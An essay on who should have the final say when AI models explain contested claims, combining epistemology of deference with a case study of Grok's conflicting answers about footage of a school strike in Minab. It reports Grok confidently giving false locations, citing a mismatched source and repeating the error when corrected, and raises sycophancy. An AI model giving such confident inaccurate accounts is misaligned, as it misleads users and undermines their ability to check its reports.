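# Who should have the final say when an AI model explains a contested claim

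## What a final say on a contested claim means

A contested claim is one that experts or the public disagree about, or one that the evidence has not yet settled. People have long taken such claims to doctors, newspapers, encyclopaedias and professional fact-checkers. Many now ask an AI model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, which writes an explanation within seconds. On the social network X, which has Grok built in, a user who doubts a post can tag Grok underneath it and ask "is this true?", and Grok usually answers publicly about a minute later. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a count of more than 1.5 million such requests in English to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, over eight months of 2025.

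When an AI model explains a contested claim, its answer competes with what specialists, volunteers and courts have concluded. Someone has the final say if they can give a ruling that no one else in the same procedure can overturn, even if the ruling is wrong. A football referee has this power during a match. It is much less clear whether anyone should have the final say over a model's explanation of a contested claim, partly because the phrase covers several different powers.

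### One video, three answers

On 28 February 2026, the first day of US and Israeli attacks on Iran, a strike hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A post on X included footage of the scene and said 51 children had been killed. A user asked Grok exactly when and where the video was filmed. Grok replied that it was from Peshawar, Pakistan, in December 2014, when the Pakistani Taliban attacked a school there.

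Chandra (2026), in *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?*, an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, traced what came next. Another user asked for proof, and Grok supplied a link to a 2014 NBC broadcast whose pictures looked nothing like the clip. When a user pointed this out, Grok replied that the two videos were identical, down to a silver car, and showed no strike on an Iranian school. It told other users that the clip was from Kabul in May 2021, and others, correctly, that it was from Minab. Grok gave all three answers within 24 hours and in the same confident tone. The reporter Nilo Tabrizy had matched the building to a spot in Minab, and the German broadcaster DW also found that Grok was wrong to link the clip to Peshawar.

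A newer model might well place the video correctly the first time. It would still have to interpret the claim, select and weigh sources, frame the dispute and usually give a verdict, and people can disagree about each step.

The question itself may need interpretation. Someone who asks "is this true?" under a post about Minab might want to know whether the footage comes from there, whether the strike happened, who launched it or how many died. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that one widely shared picture of the burials was AI-generated, although the strike had reportedly taken place, so "false" would be the right answer about the picture but badly wrong about the deaths. Iran's foreign minister posted a different photograph, of rows of small fresh graves. Some opposition accounts called that one AI-generated too, but it was authentic (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). According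 to ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026), Grok told some users that images of the graves came from Jakarta and gave others a different location.

Grok's Peshawar reply cited the BBC, NBC and CNN. Readers can check a named outlet, which is how the NBC link was discredited. Only 30.4% of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren collected from January and February 2026 named or linked a source. Another 59.8% referred to unspecified reports or searches, and the rest made claims without mentioning any source.

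How a model weighs its sources is harder to inspect. The Kabul reply discounted news of the strike because it came "only from Iranian state media". The reply that got Minab right listed IRIB, which is also Iranian state media, among its supports. Nobody outside can see why the same kind of source counted against the story in one answer and for it in the other. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a Google paper, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) call the way current models weigh conflicting sources "largely opaque". They want a model to disclose, on request, how much weight it gave to each side of conflicting evidence and what would overturn its conclusion. They also concede that the reasoning a model writes out today may be a plausible story for an output it would have produced anyway.

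Two answers can agree on most of the facts and still differ in framing. In February 2026 Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, praised it for refusing to "equivocate" on whether the United States stands on stolen land. Landymore's *Elon Musk Boasts That Grok Says America Isn't Built on Stolen Land* compares three chatbots' answers. Grok's was no, ChatGPT's short answer was yes, and Claude's treated the matter as a "contested question" and gave the case for each. As Landymore quotes them, the answers differ less over what happened than over whether "stolen" is the right word for conquest, broken treaties and forced removal. Landymore's outlet then asked Grok the question and got a very different answer from the one Musk was praising.

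Even the verdict can be unclear. Across the 24,439 questioned posts for which Wack and Warren had an answer, Grok's verdict was true for 40.0%, false for 37.9% and mixed for 20.0%, with no real verdict on the remaining 2.1%. Two people independently sorted 100 of the replies into those categories and agreed on 84. They almost never differed when both saw a plain true or false. They had trouble telling a qualified yes or no from a mixed answer, as ordinary readers presumably do too.

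### Four kinds of contested claim

What a good answer looks like depends on why people disagree.

Experts are sometimes divided, as philosophers are over what a layperson should do on finding a far better-informed source. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes two camps. One, which includes Linda Zagzebski, thinks the source's verdict should replace the layperson's own reasons. The other, which includes Jennifer Lackey, thinks the verdict should count as a weighty reason alongside them. A model that presents either position as settled misrepresents the field, even if it argues well.

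On other claims, experts agree but much of the public does not. Large studies have found that thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative in some vaccines, is safe at vaccine doses, but many people don't believe them. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a conversation in which a user asks Grok about thimerosal's side effects. Grok cites the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in calling them "usually mild", then mentions studies suggesting greater toxicity when thimerosal is combined with another mercury compound. Two questions later, the user asks whether the CDC is a reliable source at all. By then the disagreement is about whom to believe, and more data on thimerosal will not settle it. Marchal and colleagues want a model to recognise a firm scientific consensus even when fringe objections are loud, and to explain a real debate where one exists.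 That is sensible, but it gives a lot of power to whoever decides which topics count as settled.

Evidence about the Minab strike kept changing after Grok's users began asking about it. The post they asked about reported 51 dead children. By 2 March Iran was reporting at least 153 dead in total, Full Fact reported an official figure of 168, and in July the Carnegie Endowment put the Iranian count at around 170, including at least 110 schoolchildren. Accounts of who was responsible changed too. In early March the US military was still looking into the incident and Israel's military said it was "not aware" of any operation there, but the Carnegie Endowment attributes the strike to the United States without qualification. "Nobody has independently confirmed this yet" could therefore have been a good answer on the first day but a bad one a week later.

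The remaining kind is a dispute about values presented as a dispute about facts. For the GrokSet study, Migliarini and colleagues collected 182,707 public conversations involving Grok, about 1.1 million posts, from March to early October 2025. In one, a user asks Grok which of three Nigerian politicians, Bola Tinubu, Peter Obi or Atiku Abubakar, it would choose as a Nigerian voter, based strictly on competence, capacity and credibility. Grok cites "available records" and gives Obi "a narrow edge" for a cleaner record. Another user then calls anyone who can't appreciate this an enemy of the nation.

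The question is only partly factual, though the three criteria make it look entirely so. What a politician did in office is a matter of record, but no amount of research can determine how much a clean record should count against, say, experience or a policy on fuel prices. Picking a winner required deciding that weighting, and the reply did so without mentioning it.

Migliarini and colleagues conclude that users frequently treat Grok as an "authoritative arbiter" in polarising debates. They base this on a reading of individual threads and a map of topics, whose ten largest include Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety. They did not count how often people ask for a ruling, and they acknowledge that their sampling may favour controversial threads. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sorted 169,137 requests from spring 2025 by purpose. It classed 36.6% as information,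 17.8% as verification and 12.5% as debate, a category that includes both "Who is right?" and whether Messi is better than Ronaldo. So people do use Grok as an arbiter, but only in a minority of requests. Bystanders don't show it much reverence either. Migliarini and colleagues estimate that Grok's posts drew 37.5% fewer replies than those of human participants in the same conversation.

Many claims belong to more than one kind. The stolen-land question is partly factual and has a scholarly literature, but "stolen" is also a moral word.

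### Knowing better and being in charge

A model that has more knowledge of a subject than the person asking may be an epistemic authority for that person, meaning a source so much better placed on the subject that its answer is a strong reason to believe a claim. Lange adopts a fuller definition from the philosopher Christoph Jäger. The source must be in a substantially better position than a particular person, in a particular domain, at a particular time; it must be able and prepared to help that person reach the truth or whatever else they are after; and the person must correctly believe this about it. Under this definition, the same model can be an authority on vaccines for a schoolteacher but not for an immunologist.

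Practical authority, by contrast, is the right to decide what is done. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, defines it as the moral power to require or forbid actions by command. He argues against an old objection to democracy, which *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) lays out in steps: political questions have true answers, a small elite knows them, those who know should rule, and therefore the elite should rule. Many democrats deny that there are true answers or that only a few people know them. Estlund disputes neither premise. He rejects the step from knowing to ruling, asking "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and naming the mistake the expert/boss fallacy.

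Estlund's everyday example is a doctor. A patient has good reason to defer to a doctor's judgement, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Religion is a stronger example, because some religious view might be true. If knowing the truth were enough to confer power, that view's adherents would be entitled to rule everyone else, including people who sincerely doubt that the adherents know it. Estlund thinks a justification for power has to be acceptable to all reasonable points of view (he excludes the crazy and the vicious), and that a claim to know the truth rarely is.

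*Authority and Expertise* reaches a similar conclusion on more practical grounds: citizens in a pluralistic society have reason to follow different experts, or none, so no expert gets general authority over all of them. Jason Brennan, who favours rule by the well-informed, replies in a passage quoted in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. He agrees that it is a fallacy to treat expertise as sufficient reason for power over others, and argues instead for keeping uninformed and irrational people from voting. Even if that argument works, it only justifies removing people from the decision. Showing that a crowd of volunteers is unfit to rule on a post would not give the model the authority to rule on it.

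Estlund still gives knowledge a role, because if fairness were all that mattered, a coin flip would do as well as an election. In his jury example, the jailer and the would-be vigilante must respect the verdict of a properly conducted trial even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to get things right. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he adds that such a procedure can bind people who never agreed to it, provided it would have been wrong of them to refuse. His argument concerns states and laws. Nobody has to obey a Grok reply, so the argument becomes relevant only when a platform, a school or a court acts on one.

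### Trust and reliance

Chandra reports that some users accused Grok of lying about Minab. Whether that charge makes sense depends on whether they had trusted Grok or merely relied on it. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, regard trust as reliance plus some further ingredient. Annette Baier distinguishes the two by how people can react when things go wrong. Someone who trusted can feel betrayed, while someone who merely relied can only be disappointed, as with an alarm clock that fails to ring. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) applies this test to robots and concludes that people rely on them rather than trust them, since a robot cannot, strictly speaking, betray anyone. By that reasoning, the users had merely relied on Grok, and any betrayal would have to come from the people who build and run it.

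Others hold what the encyclopedia calls risk-assessment views, on which trusting something just means judging that the risk of relying on it is low. Marchal and colleagues likewise call a model trustworthy if it behaves competently, honestly and in ways that can be checked, whatever goes on inside it.

The distinction still matters because someone who trusts a model in Lars Hertzberg's sense has already given it the final say over what they believe. The robot paper quotes his remark that if I trust you in some respects and distrust you in others, I have kept the ultimate judgement for myself, and so have not really placed my trust in you. The user who opened the NBC link relied on Grok but kept the ultimate judgement, and could stop relying on it.

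### Four decisions inside one phrase

"Final say" can mean the power to decide which answer a platform displays, what a person should believe, what an institution acts on, or who may correct the record. Different people can hold these powers.

Whether a correction is displayed can have nothing to do with whether it is true. Community Notes is the system on X in which volunteers and AI accounts write corrections to posts and human raters decide which ones readers see. X's rules let a note appear under a post only if its writer marks the post as potentially misleading. Wack and Warren found 2,981 notes whose writers vouched for posts that Grok users had questioned. None of these notes appeared, although raters marked them "Helpful" in 60.6% of ratings, compared with 50.0% for notes that flagged posts in the same set. X says it plans to change the rule. Grok's replies appear without any rater's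 approval, though Bobek and colleagues found that they typically reach small audiences.

A ruling cannot settle what people believe. Estlund allows that people may form their opinions about justice from whatever sources they think best, even while the law binds them. A neighbour can accept that a jury's verdict stands and still think the defendant is innocent.

Institutions can't leave a question open in the same way. A newspaper that has the Minab clip must run it or hold it by the deadline, and an editor who thinks the footage is genuine may still hold it, because publishing a fake would do more harm than publishing late. Somebody must have practical authority, the right to make that decision, and the decision can stand for that day's paper even if it turns out to be wrong.

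Correcting the record takes a further power. The user who spotted the NBC mismatch pointed it out publicly but got the same wrong answer in more detail. Professional fact-checkers do not necessarily fare better. When Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, several gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had published articles about those images and claims.

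## The case for deferring to the model

Grok's three answers about Minab show that a model can be badly wrong, but they don't show that its users would have done better alone. Few people who saw that clip could have worked out where it was filmed, and a guess based on the look of the building or the politics of the account that posted it would have been very unreliable. The case for deferring to a model starts from this comparison, because the model only has to be more reliable than the person asking.

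Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. On some range of questions, the model gives the right answer more often than the reader does.
2. The reader has good grounds for believing this.
3. A reader who wants true answers will get the most of them by adopting the model's answer every time, and fewer by mixing in their own judgement.
4. So, on those questions, the reader should let the model's answer replace their own reasons.

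The conclusion concerns belief only. It gives nobody the right to decide what X displays or what a newspaper prints.

### From obeying to believing

The argument comes from the philosophy of law. In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He defends the service conception, in which an authority serves its subjects by helping them act on reasons they already have. Its power over them is legitimate if they would do this better by following its directives than by working things out alone. In what is called preemption, the directive then replaces their own weighing of the reasons instead of becoming one more reason to weigh.

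Raz concedes that many readers found the account implausible, and that it may look too thin. As a theory of power, it also faces Estlund's question of why expertise gives anyone the right to command. That question has less force against a theory of belief, which involves no commands.

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, applies Raz's account to belief. If an authority believes something, that fact replaces a person's other reasons for and against believing it. This is justified if the person conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth and avoid falsehood by believing the authority than by trying to figure the matter out themselves. Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority* adds that the reason must not depend on what the authority believes, so if the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had reason to believe the opposite too.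 Someone who accepts Grok's verdicts on vaccines only when they match what they already thought fails this demanding test and isn't deferring to Grok.

The view is less servile than it sounds, because the person still decides whether to treat a source as an authority. Zagzebski, whose main example is the Catholic Church, allows that a member may conclude that the Church is no more likely than they are to be right about a particular teaching. A member who often concluded this would have weaker grounds for treating the Church as an authority in general. One critic, Trent Dougherty, doubts that people can set their own reasons aside at all, and Zagzebski agrees that the psychology needs closer study.

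### Whether software can be an authority

Zagzebski counts GPS navigation systems as authorities, though of a weaker sort than people, since no trust passes between the driver and the device. But standard definitions require an authority to have beliefs and to intend to communicate them, which would probably exclude current AI models. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, describes how Rico Hauswald avoids this exclusion by defining an epistemic authority as anything that supplies indicators of truth strong enough that a person should believe what they indicate. Bell objects that tree rings would then be authorities on the age of trees, which reduces authority to mere reliability. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) goes further and denies that an AI system can have genuine epistemic expertise, however accurate its predictions.

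Counting the rings is enough for someone who only wants to know how old a tree is, but some people expect more than accuracy from an authority, such as a willingness to explain itself. Jäger's definition of an authority, which Lange adopts, also requires the source to be able and prepared to help. Lange thinks some AI systems could meet this definition and calls them artificial epistemic authorities. AI preemptionism is Lange's name for the view that their outputs should replace a user's own reasons.

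Lange sees the appeal of deferring to a model because some specialised systems don't tire, lack certain human biases and improve faster than a specialist can. Lange also lists freedom from social and economic pressures, but it is hard to believe a chatbot is free of them when its owner publicly praises its political answers.

### The track record in numbers

The case for deferring to the model depends mainly on the claim that readers who mix in their own judgement score lower than those who defer. Suppose a model and a reader both answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The model gets 90 right and the reader gets 70. Their errors are independent, so the reader does no better or worse on the questions the model gets wrong than on the rest.

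| | Reader right | Reader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 63 | 27 |
| Model wrong | 7 | 3 |

The reader and the model disagree on 34 questions. The model is right on 27 of those (about 79%) and the reader on the other 7. A reader who always defers scores 90. One who keeps their own answer in half the disagreements, chosen at random, scores 80, which is the 63 that both got right plus half of the 27 and half of the 7. Keeping their own answer in one disagreement in ten lowers the score to 88. These scores don't depend on the errors being independent, because if the model is right on 20 more questions than the reader overall, it must also be right on 20 more of the disagreements.

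Arnon Keren, who accepts preemption but not this argument for it, points out that a reader can also suspend judgement. In the example, a reader who believes an answer only when the model agrees with them ends up with 63 true beliefs, 3 false ones and 34 open questions. Compared with always deferring, that avoids 7 errors but gives up 27 truths. That is worthwhile only to someone who thinks a false belief is nearly four times as bad as a true one is good. An editor deciding whether to run the Minab clip might well think so. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgement too, and that a reader gets the best record by withholding when the authority does, but grants that someone who hates falsehood more than they love truth could reasonably withhold more often.

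The example also shows that the dispute between preemption and the total evidence view, which adds the authority's verdict to a person's own reasons, can be smaller than it looks. A reader who gives their own opinion the weight it deserves will still side with the model in every disagreement, because the model is 79% likely to be right in those cases. But their opinion should affect how sure they are. A strict preemptor is 90% sure every time, while a reader who weighs both opinions is about 95% sure when they agree and 79% sure when they don't. An editor who wants to be 85% sure before publishing can therefore use even a mediocre opinion. Independence does matter here, because the reader's agreement adds much less if their opinion comes from the same news reports that the model searched.

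### How a reader can beat the model

The track-record argument works only if the reader can't tell when they are likely to be right and the model wrong, and sometimes they can. Suppose the reader recognises 3 of the 7 questions that they got right and the model got wrong, and defers on everything else. They score 93. Overruling the model once when it was right lowers that to 92, and three such mistakes bring it back to 90. Overruling raises the score whenever it is right more often than wrong. The highest possible score this way is 97, because the reader and the model are both wrong on three questions.

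Spotting an error doesn't always take expertise. In an example that philosophers use against preemption, a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. The patient knows no medicine but can see that something has gone wrong. Similarly, the user who opened Grok's NBC link needed no training in geolocation to notice that the two videos looked nothing alike.

Readers can also gain from knowing which kinds of question a model is bad at. Suppose 80 of the 100 questions concern settled science, where the model gets 78 right, and 20 concern footage from the past day, where it gets 12 right, for the same total of 90. A reader who would get 70% of each kind right alone will score 92 if they defer on the science and use their own judgment on the footage, even if they can't identify any of the model's individual mistakes.

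Defenders of preemption reply that if the reader is better placed to judge fresh footage, the model was never an authority for them on that subject, and that if the patient is surer about the pills than about the doctor, they should stop treating the doctor as an authority here. This reply preserves the principle but makes it much less useful, because deferring to whoever is more reliable on a question is sound advice, but nearly all the difficulty lies in finding out who that is.

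### Three objections to letting the model decide

Lange argues that familiar objections to preemption become more serious when the authority is a machine. One is that preemption encourages uncritical deference. Any authority will sometimes miss a reason that a layperson has, but a system with an excellent record can seem to have considered everything, so users may assume it has already allowed for their own reasons and drop them. In the example, those reasons would have let users catch as many as seven errors.

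Another objection is entrenchment, which Jennifer Lackey first raised about human communities. Members of a corrupt or irrational group who defer to its authorities find it hard to reassess them later. Lange adds that AI systems can shape what people see, often invisibly, and that they don't show the hesitation, self-doubt or incoherence that help people recognize a bad human authority. The last claim seems too strong, since Grok publicly contradicted itself about Minab within a day, but each user saw mainly their own thread, where the answer looked confident.

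The remaining objection is that people who defer lose their own reasons and get nothing in return. In Lange's example, a doctor adopts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features it weighed most heavily, and so gives up a medical judgement for a bare verdict. Christoph Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) calls Zagzebski's wholesale replacement of reasons a "Hobbesian approach", after Thomas Hobbes, who wanted subjects to submit their judgement to a sovereign.

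A determined preemptor could accept that loss, since the diagnosis is still more likely to be right. But constant deference makes errors harder to catch over time. Lange worries about "expertise atrophy", in which specialists who always defer lose the skill to check the system. The same could happen to ordinary readers. If the reader in the example got so out of practice that their answers were no better than coin flips, they would disagree with the model on 50 questions and be right on only 5 of them. Overruling the model would then almost never be worth the risk, partly because the reader had lost the skill by deferring.

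### Lange's four conditions

Lange's alternative is a version of the total evidence view, but in practice it works as a default with exceptions. The reader withholds deference, or reconsiders it, if any of these holds:

- the claim lies outside the system's validated domain;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees;
- the reader has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

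Otherwise, the reader defers to the model. This policy is closer to preemption than its label suggests, and much closer than Lackey's position. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* rejects any general policy of always adding an authority's reasons to one's own or always substituting them. Still, the conditions are sensible because each identifies disagreements where the model is more likely than usual to be wrong.

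The condition that a model be validated in the relevant domain is hard to apply to a general chatbot. Someone can validate a tool that reads chest X-rays within its domain, but a chatbot that will discuss anything has no such boundary that a reader could look up. A strict reading of the condition would therefore rule out deferring to the chatbot on nearly everything, while a loose reading leaves the reader unsure when to defer.

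Looking for recurring errors requires a record of the model's answers, and one person's experience is a poor record. Suppose a reader checks ten answers and finds at most one mistake. A model that is right 90% of the time would pass that test about 74% of the time, but a model that is right only 70% of the time, no better than the reader, would still pass about 15% of the time. The reader also needs another way to find the correct answers, which they lack when the claim is contested.

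When experts are divided on a claim, a comparably reliable authority disagrees with the model almost by definition, so under the condition about conflicting authorities, the reader shouldn't defer to the model, whatever it says. The reader can still defer when experts agree but much of the public doesn't, as on thimerosal, because the doubters aren't a comparable authority. This seems right in both cases, but the reader first has to know whether experts are divided. When two models disagree, the reader also has to choose between them. Bell suggests judging them as one would judge rival human experts, by their track records, their biases and whether others agree with them, all of which take some effort to discover.

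Ordinary readers are best placed to use the condition about independent reasons. Someone who went to school in Minab and recognises the building knows something Grok may not have considered. Lange suggests that such a person could give the model the new reason and ask for an updated assessment. This is worth trying, but the new assessment can also be wrong. Grok repeated its mistake when a user objected to the NBC video, and a sycophantic model might accept a bad objection.

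The conditions for deferring to the model don't help with questions of values, such as how much a candidate's clean record should count in a Nigerian election. The argument for deference depends on a track record of right answers, and there is no agreed way to judge which answers to these questions are right.

Lange accepts that few current systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing reliability checks and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. Some medical imaging systems come close. But a reader who decides that a chatbot falls short still has to believe something, and the chatbot may still be the best source available, since the reader's own unaided guess may be worse.

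### Models that give reasons

In parts of the argument, Lange assumes a system that returns only an output. Current chatbots usually write out an argument and can link to sources, so the charge of opacity may no longer hold.

Whether a model's explanation is open enough depends on what the reader wants to know. Readers can often check whether the stated reasons support the claim, at least when the model names its sources, which Grok usually didn't, but they can't tell from the reply alone whether those reasons produced the answer. Someone who wants to know where a video comes from only needs to check the source. If the link leads to matching footage, it doesn't matter how the model found it. Lange and Bell both acknowledge that the reasoning behind a human expert's answer is often hidden too.

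The objection about losing one's reasons is weaker against a chatbot than against a diagnostic system that outputs a single word, because the chatbot gives the reader new reasons in place of the old ones. But when a claim depends on weighing many conflicting sources, checking each link won't reveal whether the model weighed them fairly. A reader who follows the links and judges them is also no longer deferring in Raz and Zagzebski's sense, and needs the model's authority less as its reasons get better.

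### A default source of facts

Many people may come to defer without following any of this reasoning. In October 2026 Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, told a journalism conference that many people could come to treat chatbots as a "truth oracle". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'AI Snake Oil' author sees chatbots evolving into a 'truth oracle'* that Narayanan expects people to ask chatbots "virtually all" factual questions like who is running for office. A Pew survey that Lichtenberg cites found that 10% of Americans already treat chatbots this way.

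Narayanan's reasons are partly technical. Chatbots now search the web, retrieve documents and write code to analyse data, and mistakes that were common a year earlier, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", have become rare. Narayanan also points to Wikipedia, which people once distrusted and now treat as much more authoritative. Narayanan estimates that the wider shift will take about a decade, but cautions that this shift is neither inevitable nor necessarily good.

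If Narayanan is right about the technology, the first premise of the argument for deference will become true of more readers on more questions. Narayanan expects contested questions to remain work for journalists, but people already take them to Grok, and somebody has to decide which questions are contested. When a reader asks a chatbot whether a vaccine ingredient is safe, the chatbot also classifies the question as contested or settled, usually without the reader noticing.

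Lange's conditions make the person who defers responsible for checking, while Marchal and colleagues, in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, place more of that responsibility on the people who build and govern the systems. They define an epistemic agent as a system that pursues goals, such as acquiring knowledge, without sustained human input and whose actions shape what people can know. An AI that gathered the day's news and published its own reports would be one. They fear that humans will stop reviewing what such agents produce, that people will lose skills, and that shared knowledge will drift away from human standards.

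They argue that to deserve trust, an agent must be demonstrably competent, make falsifiable claims, and behave in epistemically virtuous ways. Their demand that a model disclose what would overturn its conclusion fits the falsifiability requirement well, since it would give an ordinary reader something definite to look for. They also want agents to serve human epistemic goals, and they call for technical systems that record where information came from and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's own resilience.

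These proposals come from researchers at a company that builds such models, and they don't specify who would do the verifying. But the argument for deference depends most on demonstrable competence, because its second premise requires good grounds for thinking the model more accurate, and ten checked answers don't provide them. A published test on thousands of questions could, though the reader would then also be deferring to the testers and would need some reason to trust them.

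## The case for leaving the final say with experts

Defenders of expert authority think it is normal to have to trust the people who tested a claim, since nearly everyone's beliefs depend on other people's work. They think those who gathered and checked the evidence should have the final say on what it shows. In their view, a model that explains a contested claim should report what the relevant experts think and how confident they are, but should not overrule them.

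### Other people's evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) admits to believing many things without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that a stalling car needs its carburettor rebuilt. Anyone could look into a few such claims, but nobody has time for all of them, and some require years of training. Hardwig argues that these beliefs can still be rational. If a doctor has good evidence for a claim, and a patient has good reason to think so, then the patient has good reason to believe the claim, even without understanding the evidence. If such beliefs were irrational, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more. The patient can check on the doctor by asking another doctor, but that means relying on the second doctor, and the chain of reliance has to end with someone who has the evidence.

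Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which reported 47 rare particle events. Building the equipment alone took about 50 person-years, and many of the authors would not have known where a given number in the paper came from.

Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson may raise objections, but only the experts can tell whether an objection is any good, so "the final court of rational appeal belongs solely to one party". The exception is when the layperson has reason to think that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Almassi agrees in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* that experts depend on one another, but rejects Hardwig's claim that a layperson who defers has no evidence.

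This is a good argument against trying to settle the safety of thimerosal, the vaccine preservative, by browsing for an evening, but it is much less clear that it works against relying on a model. Hardwig defines experts by their sustained and relevant inquiry, which doesn't require them to be human. A model that had read the toxicology literature and reanalysed the data might qualify. Those who would rank human experts above models therefore need to identify something the experts have that models don't.

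### Someone to hold responsible

Accountability may be one reason to leave the final say with experts. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes how scientific communities manage their members' dependence on each other by training newcomers, reviewing each other's papers, and expecting everyone to keep records that a colleague could check. These safeguards also depend on trust, since a reviewer can be careless or dishonest. Many philosophers of science therefore hold that science needs trust in the full moral sense, which can be placed only in agents who can take responsibility for what they do.

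Ordinary instruments fit this account because somebody understands them and takes responsibility for them. People who cross a bridge, for example, trust its engineers. Koskinen argues that many AI tools don't fit, because nobody, including their developers, can fully follow how they reach their results. Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, psychedelic-looking sticker that made image classifiers label almost any scene a toaster, and it still isn't entirely clear why this works. Scientists who use such a classifier rely on decisions that no one can vouch for.

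Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that human minds are opaque too. People can't observe all the processes behind their own judgements, so if opacity ruled out trust, nobody could trust scientists either. Koskinen, whom Peters quotes, answers that scientists can publicly provide everything others need to evaluate a conclusion. Peters asks what they provide in practice. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease might point to plaques on the scan, training on thousands of other scans, and an accurate record. Software can provide much the same for a classifier by highlighting the parts of an image that mattered most. Developers can then test that explanation by masking those parts and checking whether the classifier does worse.

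Peters would trust developers to a degree if their model is accurate, AI experts have verified it, scientists helped design it, someone monitors and constrains it, and its explanations are faithful enough to how it works. Peters seems right that opacity doesn't distinguish models from experts. But under these conditions people still answer for the tool, which is a large part of what Koskinen asked for. The conditions also suit a scan classifier better than a chatbot, because no team of toxicologists can vet in advance everything a chatbot will say about thimerosal.

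Accountability is also a better reason to have a person sign off on a decision than to believe what that person says. Toxicologists who misreport evidence risk their careers, which encourages them to be careful, but a careful person can still be less accurate than an instrument that can't be held accountable.

### Reporting without ruling

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, distinguishes two kinds of question, which helps describe the job this view leaves for a model. A field's primary questions are the ones its researchers want to answer, such as whether thimerosal harms children. Its secondary questions are about what evidence exists and what prominent researchers think of it. Someone who has mastered only the secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense, and may be wrong about the primary ones.

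A model could be an excellent weak expert, one that reports what experts believe without judging whether they are right. Cheng's *The Consensus Rule* recommends a similar restriction for courts, which would ask whether the scientific community believes that a drug causes a disease instead of whether it does.

A report of expert opinion is easier to check than a verdict, because the reader can compare it with what the experts have published. But a report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, so a good one on thimerosal would also have to explain how much weight toxicologists give to the studies that Grok presented alongside the CDC's view.

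### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman mainly asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, without first becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, interests and biases, and track records. Readers can apply the same tests to a model, with mixed results.

Novices usually can't judge an expert's technical premises, but they can notice that one side rebuts every objection while the other never does. Goldman treats this as a fallible sign of expertise. Quick, smooth delivery is a weaker sign, since a well-coached witness can have it too. Both signs are nearly useless with a chatbot, which can produce a fluent rebuttal within seconds whether it is right or wrong. Readers can still check any premises that take no expertise to assess, as the user who opened Grok's NBC link did.

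**Credentials.** A degree shows that established experts think someone has mastered a field's methods and basic facts. A model can pass the same exams, but its results may mean less. Examiners assume, from experience with people, that a student who answers their questions can also handle related tasks the exam left out.

**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Checking for interests also works well with AI models, because readers can ask what a model's owner stands to gain from an answer. It is much harder for a novice to detect a bias shared by a whole field or by several companies' models.

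Goldman thinks **track records** may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can sometimes check them because a question that only experts can answer today may be easy for anyone to answer later. It takes an astronomer to predict whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. This test carries over to AI models better than the others, since it doesn't depend on how the model works. But a toxicologist builds up a record over a career, whereas a company may replace a model before anyone can check its harder predictions.

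**Agreement.** Whether the agreement of other experts adds anything depends on how they came to agree.

### When agreement is evidence

Goldman uses probability theory to show why counting heads isn't enough. Suppose that an expert, X, endorses a claim. A reader should multiply the odds that the claim is true by

P(X endorses it | it is true) ÷ P(X endorses it | it is false).

If a second expert, Y, agrees, the reader should multiply the odds again by

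P(Y endorses it | X does, and it is true) ÷ P(Y endorses it | X does, and it is false).

Suppose each expert endorses 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and the reader starts out 50% confident in a claim. Expert X's endorsement triples the odds, which raises the probability to 75%. If expert Y reached the same view independently, Y's endorsement raises the probability to 90%. But if Y believes whatever X believes, the probability stays at 75%, however many more followers X has. It also stays at 75% if Y follows X only 80% of the time, provided that Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong.

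A colleague who checks an expert's argument for flaws, and would probably have found a serious one, adds evidence by agreeing, even if the colleague isn't completely independent of the expert. Scientists often check each other's work this way, so their agreement usually means more than agreement among a guru's disciples.

A chatbot that repeats a scientific academy's statement adds no evidence for it, and two chatbots may give the same answer because they were trained on the same articles. When a model's answer matches the experts', the match is further evidence only if it would have been less likely had the experts been wrong.

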